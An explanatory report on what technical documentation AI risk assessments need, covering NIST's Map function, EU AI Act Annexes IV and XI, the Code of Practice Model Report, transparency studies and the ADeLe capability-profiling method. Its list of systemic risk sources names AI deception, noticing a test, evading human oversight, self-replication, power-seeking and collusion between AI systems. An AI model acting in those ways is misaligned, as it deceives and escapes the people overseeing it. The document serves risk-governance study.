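# Technical documentation for AI risk assessment, and whether third-party evaluations can replace a developer's own

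## What an AI risk assessment does and what it needs to know

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement about what harm an AI system could cause, how likely and how severe that harm is, and whether the people responsible for the system should accept it. Engineers have assessed reactors and aircraft in this way for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. This method works when engineers can list the ways a machine fails. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, because it accepts almost any request and its users connect it to many kinds of other software. Assessors therefore depend on a written record of what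 the model can do, what it tends to do and where it has failed.

What does somebody have to write down about an AI system before anyone can assess its risks? And may an outside tester supply that record, or only the company that built the system?

The answers vary with the system. One example is a hiring assistant that an employer buys. It is built on a language model, and it reads applications, summarises each candidate and recommends whom to interview. Another is a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its day, that a developer is about to release. It is good enough at programming that it might help someone break into computer networks.

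### Models and systems

A model is the trained network that turns input into output. A system is that model together with its tools, instructions and safeguards, in the form people use. The hiring assistant is a system, and the language model is one part of it. The same model might be used in a poetry app and in a program that emails rejections to applicants without anyone checking them.

Risk depends heavily on the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, notes that one model can pose different risks when it answers single prompts than when it runs in a continuing process of planning, action and feedback. A system of modest ability can also matter a great deal if enough people rely on it or if it does a critical job.

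The law does not always separate models from systems in the same way. In the EU, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act. The code's chapter on severe, large-scale risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to providers of models, not systems. But its signatories recognise that they should consider, as far as they can foresee, the software others may build the model into and the computing power available when it runs. So a developer has to guess at systems that do not exist yet. The employer, by contrast, can watch its own hiring assistant at work but knows little about how the model inside it was developed.

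### The steps of an assessment

Published frameworks divide risk assessment into different steps. Signatories of the EU code commit to identifying the risks, analysing each one, determining whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adding safeguards and starting again. The process is easier to follow as six steps: setting the context, identifying risks, analysing them, estimating their likelihood and severity, deciding, and monitoring.

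Setting the context means writing down who will use the system, for what, on whom and under which rules. The employer needs to know which jobs the assistant covers, how many people apply, and whether a recruiter reads the applications it rejects. The developer of the frontier model needs to know who will get access, whether the model can run code or reach the internet, and which requests its filters block. Without these facts, an assessor cannot tell a serious weakness from a harmless one. For example, a tendency to misread foreign diplomas matters far more to a hospital that recruits nurses abroad than to a firm that hires locally.

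The assessor then lists the ways harm could arise. The employer's list might include the rejection of qualified older applicants, false statements about someone's work history, and applicants who hide instructions to the software in their CVs. To write it, the employer needs incident reports from similar products and whatever the developer has disclosed about the model's weaknesses. Part of the frontier developer's list is compulsory. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers under the EU code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and they write scenarios of how each risk on the list could unfold.

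In the analysis, assessors try to work out how each harm would come about and whether the system is capable enough, or flawed enough, to contribute to it. Cyberattacks also depend on people and machines that the developer does not control. Jackson and colleagues describe several ways in which a model can make attacks worse. It can raise the chance that a single step succeeds, allow more attempts in the same time, bring in novices who previously lacked the skill, and help an attacker coordinate the stages. Each needs separate evidence, since a trial with expert hackers is a poor guide to what beginners could do.

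Researchers use the word "uplift" for the difference between what people achieve with a model and without it. Methods for measuring it are still unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a first draft of guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for public comment from 24 November 2026 until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST's current term for AI in general.

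The fourth step assigns a likelihood and a severity to each harm. Suppose that 20,000 people apply to the employer in a year and the assistant misstates the work history of one in a hundred, producing 200 false records. If recruiters check every summary against the CV and catch nine errors in ten, 20 get through, and each may keep someone from getting a job. These numbers are hypothetical, but a real estimate would also need an error rate, the number of applicants and the share of errors that recruiters catch, and testing the software provides only the error rate.

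Nobody has figures this clear for cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues sort the available evidence into experiments, historical data and expert judgement, and find problems with all three. For instance, the common portals that track software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether an attack involved AI. Signatories of the EU code may give a qualitative estimate instead of a probability distribution or a score, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

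Whoever makes the decision compares the risk estimate with a limit, which means little if it is chosen after the result is known. Signatories of the EU code write their criteria into a safety framework and apply them with a safety margin. The margin allows for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, abilities that emerge after the assessment, and users who bypass the safeguards. The decision-maker therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, as well as what they found. The employer only has to decide whether to buy the tool, refuse it, or buy it on condition that a recruiter reads every rejected application.

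Monitoring continues after release because the tool and its uses keep changing. The employer may extend the tool from warehouse jobs to nursing, or the vendor may swap in a newer model. Under the EU code, developers collect user feedback and incident reports, run lighter tests at trigger points they have defined, and repeat the full process when the model's use or its integration into other software changes substantially. They need a dated record of earlier results to compare the new ones with.

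### Evaluation and assessment

An evaluation is a test or set of tests with a result, such as a model solving 70 of 100 hacking exercises. An assessment is a judgement based on evaluations and other evidence, and it ends in a decision.

People easily confuse evaluations with risk assessments, because an evaluation yields a number and an assessment often does not. Jackson and colleagues write that capability evaluations are not direct measures of risk. They consider a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score, most useful for showing that an ability exists, and a poor guide to how likely its use is or how serious the consequences would be. Someone who knows about the 70 solved exercises still has to find out who would attack, whom they would attack, and how well the targets defend themselves. This affects who may supply the record, since an outside tester can deliver an excellent evaluation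 without having assessed the risk.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

A capability is something a model can do when its testers set it up to perform at its best, while a propensity is something it tends to do. CSET gives the example of a tendency to hallucinate, or state invented facts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a guide to keeping AI systems under human control, defines affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to a system. Examples include internet access, a company email account and the number of users.

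The false work histories show why an assessor needs to know about all three. The assistant has the capability to write a fluent, plausible summary, so recruiters believe it. It has a propensity to fill gaps in a CV with an invented job or dismissal. Its affordances include sending rejections to thousands of people without human review. Removing any one of these would reduce the risk. Recruiters wouldn't trust a clumsier model's summaries. A model that left gaps blank wouldn't pass on invented histories. And if the assistant could only draft notes for a recruiter who has the CV open, the recruiter would catch most of the inventions.

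The frontier model fits the same pattern. It may be able to find and exploit a flaw in a network, but the danger also depends on whether it tends to refuse such requests and whether it has the tools to carry out the attack itself. *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, similarly states that systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and that conditions of misuse, reliability, autonomy and access to tools also affect it.

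These categories overlap. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks, includes the case of a model that generates falsehoods, which one can describe as either a capability for fiction or a failure at truthfulness. The catalogue also separates abilities inherent in a model from those it acquires through external tools, and the latter overlap with affordances. A missing ability can also cause harm, as when a self-driving car causes an accident because it does not recognise an object, so a record that lists only strengths would leave out some sources of harm.

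Affordances are the easiest of these for the employer to change. The first advice in *The Loss of Control Playbook* is to consider whether the task needs each affordance. An employer may be unable to retrain the model, but it can switch off automatic rejections.

### Risk mapping and NIST's Map function

Risk mapping links each possible harm to the context, users and system properties that could produce it. The Map function in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations of any size or sector, is a public template for this work. NIST divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, Map establishes the context, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers the response. According to *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that sets out these functions, Measure and Manage both build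 on the results of Map.

An employer applying Map's five categories to the hiring assistant would first document its purpose, users and legal setting, and how much risk the firm will tolerate (Map 1). It would record what task the software performs and the limits of its knowledge (Map 2), then compare its capabilities, expected benefits and costs with appropriate benchmarks (Map 3). It would examine the components, including the language model that the vendor bought from another company (Map 4). It would then record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, based on the expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders (Map 5).

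NIST's *Map*, a chapter of the companion Playbook, lists suggested actions for each category. One is to examine how a change in a model's objective affects the number of candidates who get a job interview. NIST also suggests looking for alternatives that do not use AI, and reviewing "off-label" uses, those outside the system's intended purpose. By the end of the mapping, the organisation should know enough to make a first go/no-go decision. NIST says the organisation may consider a "no-go" if mapping the risk is prohibitively difficult.

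Map thus covers the early steps of an assessment and a first estimate. It is less useful for the frontier model. An employer can learn much from past uses of hiring software, but past uses reveal little about an ability that no earlier model had. NIST also states that the actions are not a checklist, and organisations may select among the categories, so two companies that follow the framework may have done very different amounts of work.

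NIST released the framework in January 2023, and its web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still carries a notice that version 1.0 is under revision. NIST had published no replacement by early December 2026. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Within Map, this most directly affects an item about the demographic diversity of the teams that establish the context, but the sequence from context to measurement does not depend on that item. In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a profile of the framework for critical infrastructure.

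### Who takes part

Several organisations usually hold pieces of the information that an assessment needs.

| Actor | Role | Hiring assistant | Frontier model with cyber skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the model or system | The AI company behind the model, and the vendor that built the assistant on it | The AI company that trains and releases the model |
| Deployer | Puts the system to use | The employer | A security firm that builds the model into its product |
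| Third-party evaluator | Tests or reviews independently of the developer | A laboratory that runs trial applications through the tool | A state institute or non-profit that runs hacking tests |
| Auditor | Checks whether an organisation followed its rules and can prove it | A firm that inspects the employer's records of bias tests | A firm that checks the developer against its own safety framework |
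| Regulator | Enforces the law | An employment or data-protection authority | In the EU, the Commission's AI Office |

One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. For example, a developer that sells its own chatbot is also its deployer. More often, different organisations fill them, and NIST observes that those in charge of one part of the process often cannot fully see or control the others. The employer cannot inspect the training data, and the model's developer may not know that a warehouse uses its model to reject job applicants.

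For regular assessments, NIST calls for internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. A company can therefore satisfy this item with staff from another department, without using outside assessors.

In US banking the roles are fairly distinct. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in credit decisions, fraud detection and other ordinary business. The framework covers vendor risk, testing and internal audit under separate headings, and examiners look at the bank's use of the technology, whoever built it. Elsewhere the roles are less settled. In May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry and academia attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents, meaning attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction.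 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

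## What the technical documentation must record

Technical documentation is the written record of how developers built a system, what it can do, where it fails and how they tested it. Its contents depend on who is writing it. NIST offers voluntary advice to any organisation. The EU AI Act has one list for high-risk systems, such as a hiring assistant that filters job applications, and another for general-purpose models, such as the language model behind that assistant. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the EU code follow the general-purpose list and promise to document considerably more.

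### Knowledge limits and test design in NIST's Map

A system's knowledge limits are the topics and situations in which nobody should rely on its output. NIST asks organisations, under item 2.2 of Map, to record these limits and how people will use and oversee the output. For the hiring assistant, the limits might include professional qualifications from countries that rarely appear in the training data. The vendor would also list unintended uses, the outside data and AI systems the product depends on, and any connection to the internet. These entries help an assessor set the context and identify risks.

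NIST also suggests testing people and software together in conditions close to real use. An employer that did this would learn what share of the assistant's errors its recruiters catch, which it needs to know to estimate likelihood.

Item 2.3 covers the design of the tests, so it serves the analysis step. It includes construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. One of NIST's examples is "hireability", which nobody can observe directly. A vendor has to choose a stand-in, perhaps whether recruiters invited similar applicants to an interview in the past. If those recruiters passed over older people, a tool that copied their choices exactly would get a perfect score and still pass over older people. A reader can notice this only if the vendor has recorded which stand-in it used.

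Under the same item, organisations check for capabilities beyond those they planned, and revisit earlier steps of the assessment if they find any. This matters more for the frontier model, because its developer may train it to write better software and discover that it has also become better at breaking into software.

Map 3 covers the system's purpose and the harm its mistakes would cause. Organisations record the expected benefits, if possible against a human baseline, and then who could be harmed, when and how. They use the record of harms to estimate severity. They also define the scope of the application. NIST points out that a chatbot with templated answers for one task is easier to assess than an open-ended one. The last two items of Map 3 cover the skills that operators need and the features that require human oversight. NIST wants organisations to test whether the oversight works.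 For the employer, that would mean checking that recruiters read the applications the assistant rejects.

### Annex IV: high-risk systems

Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the vendor will have to write the documentation before it sells the system and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11*, the text of this duty as amended in July 2026, also requires the documentation to give national authorities and the bodies that certify products enough information to check that the system complies with the law.

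The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of the technical documentation in nine points. A vendor starts with a general description covering the system's intended purpose, its version, the software and hardware around it, and the instructions for the employer.

The second point covers development. The vendor describes any pre-trained model it took from another company, what it designed the system to optimise, where the training data came from, and how staff labelled and cleaned it. An assessor can use this to identify risks, since a tool trained on one firm's past hiring may reproduce that firm's habits. The vendor also describes its testing: the procedures, the test data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination. It must keep the test logs, and the people responsible must date and sign the test reports so that an authority that doubts a result knows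 whom to ask.

Point 3 covers the system's capabilities and limitations. The vendor must give the overall accuracy it expects for the intended purpose, and the accuracy for the specific groups on whom the employer will use the system. An overall figure can hide poor accuracy for one group. In an invented example, the assistant summarises 98% of 20,000 applications correctly, which leaves 400 errors. If 1,000 applicants have foreign diplomas and it gets only 80% of theirs right, 200 of the errors, half the total, affect 5% of applicants. Point 3 also covers foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it helps with both identifying and analysing risks.

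Point 4, a single line, requires the vendor to explain why its performance metrics suit this particular system. It is the Annex's closest counterpart to NIST's construct validity, but it sets no criteria for a good explanation. The remaining points cover the risk management system, later changes, the standards applied, the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring after sale.

Much of Annex IV depends on the system's intended purpose. If a vendor documents a tool for hiring warehouse workers and an employer then uses it to hire nurses, the documented accuracy figures do not apply to that use.

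### Annex XI: general-purpose models

Section 1 of the AI Act's *Annex XI* applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must record the tasks the model should perform, the kinds of systems others can build it into, the acceptable uses, the release date, the architecture and size, the formats it accepts and the licence. The provider must also describe the main design choices, the training data, the computing power used for training and the model's energy consumption.

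This helps an assessor predict where a model will fail. For example, a model trained on very little Polish will probably misread some Polish CVs. But Section 1 has no entry for test results, only for the data used in testing, so the company behind the hiring assistant's model could complete every item without recording how often the model invents facts.

Section 2 adds evaluation results, but only for the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. Their providers describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. They can use public test protocols or other methods. Where applicable, they also describe adaptations such as further training, and adversarial testing, in which people attack the model to find its failures. Most of this supports the analysis step. The code is much more specific than Section 2, which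 has only three points and leaves open how many results a provider reports and how much it explains about each.

### The Model Report

The code has three chapters, and only the safety and security chapter is specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they release one of the most advanced models. Measures 7.1 to 7.3 set out the core contents of that report.

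Measure 7.1 mainly sets the context. The developer describes the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and affordances, its training method and data, and how all these differ from its earlier models. It also describes past and expected uses, including any use of the model to build, oversee or test other models. Finally, it supplies a specification of how the model should behave, which lets an assessor tell a failure from a design choice. The specification covers which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything).

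Most of the evidence comes under Measure 7.3. Developers explain how they identified risks, what they assumed about the model's use, and how probable and severe they estimate each harm to be. They include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, they describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, which is the work of drawing out the model's strongest performance. They also compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with human baselines where these apply. Baselines help readers interpret a score. Solving 70 of 100 hacking exercises is a stronger result if a first-year student solves 10 of them than if the student solves 75.

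A developer must document "all" relevant evaluations, so it can't report only its favourable runs. But it also decides, at least at first, which evaluations are "relevant".

The developer attaches at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that others can check the scores. Five samples are usually enough to expose a common fault. If the scoring software wrongly marks 30% of answers as failures, the chance that at least one of the five shows it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. For a fault that affects 2% of answers, the chance is about 10%. To help catch rarer faults, the code also requires developers to add any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and it allows the AI Office to ask for a larger sample.

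Measure 7.3 also requires the developer to compare the risk with safeguards in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. If the frontier model were harmless only because a filter blocks hacking requests, the comparison would show whoever decides on the release how much depends on the filter. The developer must also describe the limitations of its safeguards and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

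Measure 7.2 covers the decision itself. The developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and which safety margins it applied. Engineers call such an argument, with its supporting evidence, a safety case. The developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail. For example, a developer might argue that its model cannot attack a company network alone because it loses track of long tasks. That argument would fail if someone gave the model a better memory tool. The people who monitor the model can then watch for these conditions, and the developer has to update the report if one of them occurs.

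If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim report without delay that gives its reasons for proceeding.

### The code's list of risk sources

A developer can only test for dangers it has thought of. The code published by the European Commission therefore lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, in Appendix 1.3 of its safety chapter.

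| Group | Sources |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and similar weapons; serious infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation and deception; autonomous operation; learning new tasks; long-range planning; reasoning about itself, including noticing a test; evading human oversight; self-replication and self-improvement; automating AI research; handling text, images, sound and other formats; using tools; controlling physical systems |
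| Propensities (10) | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities harmfully; hallucination and misinformation; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; lawlessness; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; colluding with other AI systems; failing to coordinate, or conflicting, with them |
| Affordances and other sources (13) | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; release strategy; level of human oversight; ease of removing guardrails; ease of stealing the model; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the affected environment; poor explainability; interactions with other AI systems; inappropriate use |

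The list works as a checklist for identifying risks. For example, a chatbot might harm the mental health of many users, which is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. The developer first adds this to its candidate risks, drawing on research, incident reports and experience with similar models. It then goes through the sources, considering whether the model is persuasive, whether it tends to use that ability in harmful ways, how many people talk to it and whether anyone oversees the conversations. The developer also considers whether the risk is systemic under the Act, meaning that it is specific to highly capable models, significant for the EU market and able to spread widely. If so, the developer includes it in the risk analysis.

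Deception is listed as both a capability and a propensity, so a developer that tests only the capability has not addressed the second entry. Several entries in the last group, such as the balance between attackers and defenders, are facts about the world that no test of the model would reveal.

The list is a useful reminder, but it does not replace judgement. Taking one source from each group gives 1,820 combinations, far more than anyone will examine, and the code does not rank them. The list is also not exhaustive, so the code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published safety frameworks of twelve developers and found that most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The frameworks concentrated on familiar categories such as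 cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Information that outside tests can and cannot recover

Some of these entries describe behaviour, which an outside tester could measure again. Others record information found only in a company's files or its staff's plans.

| Information | Assessment step | Who holds it | Can a test from outside recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and planned uses | Setting the context | Developer and deployer | Usually not |
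| Training data: sources, selection, cleaning | Identifying risks, analysis | Developer | Usually not; at most fragments |
| Architecture and training method | Identifying risks, analysis | Developer | Mostly not, unless the developer releases the model for download |
| Capabilities | Analysis | Developer, and evaluators with access | Yes, though weak elicitation gives too low a result |
| Propensities, such as inventing facts | Identifying risks, analysis | Developer, deployer, and evaluators with access | Partly; the rate varies with the prompts and the setting |
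| Accuracy for particular groups | Analysis, estimation | Vendor, and deployers that keep records | Yes, with suitable test cases |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Analysis | Developer | Usually not |
| Effect of each safeguard | Analysis, estimation | Developer | Partly; it takes access to a version without the safeguard |
| Logs and samples from the developer's own tests | Analysis | Developer | No; a tester can only run new tests |
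| Number of users and actual uses | Estimation, monitoring | Developer and deployer | No |
| Safety margin and reasons for proceeding | Decision | Developer | No |
| Incidents and near misses | Monitoring | Developer, deployer, authorities | No; public reports supply some |
| Planned changes to the model | Monitoring | Developer | No |

Training data is the most awkward gap, because it affects the entries that a tester can recover. If the hacking exercises and their solutions were in the training data, the model may have memorised them, and its 70 out of 100 would overstate its skill with unfamiliar networks. A tester can avoid this problem by writing new exercises, but still can't work out how far memorisation inflated the developer's own published scores.

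Planned uses are hard to recover by testing a system. An evaluator could prompt the hiring assistant any number of times without learning that the employer intends to extend it to nurses next spring.

### How complete published documentation is

For the rows marked "no", outsiders depend on what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each about one piece of public information. Two members of the research team scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89% of cases. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

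The average in the previous edition was 58, but the fall is hard to interpret because only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several others stricter. The evidence that disclosure is low is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has declined. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

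Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and test questions. Four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. The average score was 15% for the properties of training data, such as its size and languages, and eight companies scored zero. The average for usage data was 25%. Outsiders thus learn most about capabilities, which they could have tested themselves, and least about training data and usage.

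Wan and colleagues see commercial motives behind this, because a high capability score helps sell a model, while a published risk may be cited in a lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, such as those for fairness and privacy.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used a cheaper method, which cost less than three dollars in total. They wrote a scoring scheme based partly on Annex IV, used software to search the web for documentation of 50 models, and had three language models vote on whether each item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. A few large developers scored about 80%, and most providers scored below 60%. The documentation lost the most points on two propensities, deception (148) and hallucination (124), and on child safety (116), each out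 of a possible 200, or four points per model.

xAI is among the best in the *Atlas* but joint last in the Index. The *Atlas* gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, while most of the Index's indicators concern matters such as data, computing power and use. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because xAI also scored zero on the Index's risk indicators. The Index covered Grok 3, and Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1, so xAI may have improved. The language models may also have scored more leniently than the Index's human scorers. A percentage for "completeness" means little without the list of items it measures, and neither study tested whether the disclosures were true.

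The same team looked at 100 model cards, the short descriptions that accompany models, on the sharing site Hugging Face. Over 90% covered architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Information about usage appeared under 97 headings, so readers would have trouble comparing two models.

System cards are supposed to describe more than the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which proposes better ones, finds that most focus on the underlying model and omit the components around it, as well as controls such as user authentication, logging and limits on the number of requests. This omission is serious for the employer, because a card about the language model has no information on whether the assistant can send rejections automatically.

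Documentation of the decision step is also thin. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Aviation has had decades to develop its practices, so the comparison is demanding, but a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The frameworks are public promises, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

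All these studies date from 2025 or use documents from that year or earlier, and they cover what companies publish. They can't show how complete the Model Reports the AI Office holds are.

### The case for brevity and secrecy

Developers have real reasons to write less. Good documentation takes staff time and requires engineers, safety teams and communications departments to work together, which Mamirov and colleagues say they seldom do. Details of training methods and data can help competitors, as well as plaintiffs in the copyright suits that several developers face over their training data. A precise description of a safeguard may also help someone get past it.

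Long documents also burden readers. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection that condenses 28 such documents into trading cards, puts the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, which few employers will read before they buy a product. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, took more than 50 pages to explain what a high-risk system's documentation should contain and how to keep it.

EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument. Small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form. Providers supply the Annex XI information as appropriate to the model's size and risk profile, and the code's signatories adjust the level of detail to the risk.

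Most of these reasons concern who reads the record and don't justify leaving it unwritten. Under the code, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and EU confidentiality rules protect what it receives. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. Putting a short summary at the top of a long record also addresses the complaint about length, since the employer can read two pages and a specialist who doubts a number can look up how the developer obtained it.

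There is some evidence that companies could publish more than they do. IBM satisfied every indicator on data, computing power and other inputs. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their models from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. One company declined to take part because it thought this sort of transparency unsuitable for firms that sell to businesses, yet the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. IBM is an imperfect example because it put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and a developer that has spent far more on a frontier model has more to lose by explaining how it built it.

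The argument for secrecy is strongest for training methods and the details of safeguards against attack. It is weak for test conditions, error rates by group and known failures, because these are of little use to a competitor and an assessor can hardly assess risk without them.

Confidential reporting solves the problem only for the regulator. The employer does not receive the Model Report, and a third-party evaluator does not receive it automatically. The public summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level, so it may omit the sample outputs, the elicitation methods and the assumptions about use. An evaluator that wants to judge the developer's assessment, rather than only run its own tests, has to get these details from the developer.

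## How benchmark results by dimension describe a system

The simplest way for a developer or outside tester to report a system's benchmark results is as a single average. The model DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can use this score to predict whether the model will solve a particular AIME question, even a plainly easy or plainly hard one, and that it is a poor guide to scores on other mathematics tests.

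An average benchmark score depends on the mix of questions as well as on the system. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the model Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of about 3,800 science-heavy questions correctly. If someone padded the test with copies of the hardest questions, the score would drop below 40%, although the model's ability in science would be unchanged. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web summary of the same research, a single model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one.

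An average score is a problem for risk mapping because it doesn't show whom the errors affect. Two hiring assistants might each summarise 80% of applications correctly, while one fails mostly on applications with foreign diplomas and the other on those with long careers and many dates. An employer who sees only the averages would think them equally risky.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use the example of a high jumper. If you know that she can clear two metres, you can predict what will happen at three, but you can't if you know only that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because you don't know how high the bar was. They add that a weaker system whose failures follow a pattern can be easier to use safely than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, since people can plan around the pattern.

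A capability profile reports a system's scores on several dimensions separately instead of averaging them. Many published charts do this by showing one accuracy figure per subject, but each figure depends on how hard the questions were. A system that scores 70% on logic tests and 50% on social reasoning tests is not necessarily better at logic, because the logic questions may have been easier. A useful profile therefore needs a measure of difficulty on each dimension.

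### The ADeLe method

Zhou and colleagues built such a measure, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). They posted a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The figures below come from the preprint.

The method starts by scoring the questions, before any system has answered them. The team wrote 18 scoring guides, one for each kind of demand a question can make. Eleven cover general abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, modelling other people's minds, and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and of everyday facts. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. They are included because a model may have memorised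 a familiar question, and may make a mistake in a long one even if each step is easy.

Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to primary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb, each level up reduces the number of people who could answer a question to about a tenth. In a well-known psychological test, a girl doesn't know that someone has moved her marble, so she looks for it where she left it. A question about where she will look may rate 4 on modelling other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning.

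The team applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, including law school admission tests, chemistry problems and olympiad mathematics. At 18 ratings per question, this required 289,944 ratings, too many for people to produce, so the language model GPT-4o did the rating. Five of the study's authors checked its ratings on 50 questions per scale. On an index of agreement where 0.7 counts as good, the five averaged 0.83 among themselves, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against the consensus they reached after discussion. Because no one outside the team checked the ratings, it remains unclear how well outsiders would agree with them.

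Next, the system answers the questions. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models and had two models grade the answers: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which was also one of the 15. For each scale, they then examined how success fell as demand rose. To keep other demands from distorting the result, they included only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one being studied. The science analysis would exclude a level 3 science question that needed level 5 logic but include one that needed level 3 logic, so weak logic can still lower a science score somewhat.

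Finally, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates and read off the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. That level is the model's ability on the scale. Llama-3.1-405B's ability on the natural sciences scale was 4.3. Adding more hard questions would hardly change this number, and testing other models would not change it, because it is based only on this model's results. The 18 abilities together form the model's profile.

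Larger models scored higher on knowledge. Models that reason step by step before answering, even small ones, did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, modelling other minds. The result on modelling other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

### How well ADeLe predicts success

A reader can use a profile to predict by hand whether a system will succeed at a task. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is below what the task demands. For better predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each model. It estimates the probability that the model will succeed on a question from the question's 18 ratings and the chance of guessing the answer.

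They compared it with two programs that made predictions from the wording of the questions. One used averaged word embeddings (numerical summaries of the words), and the other was a language model retrained for the purpose. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

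| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Retrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

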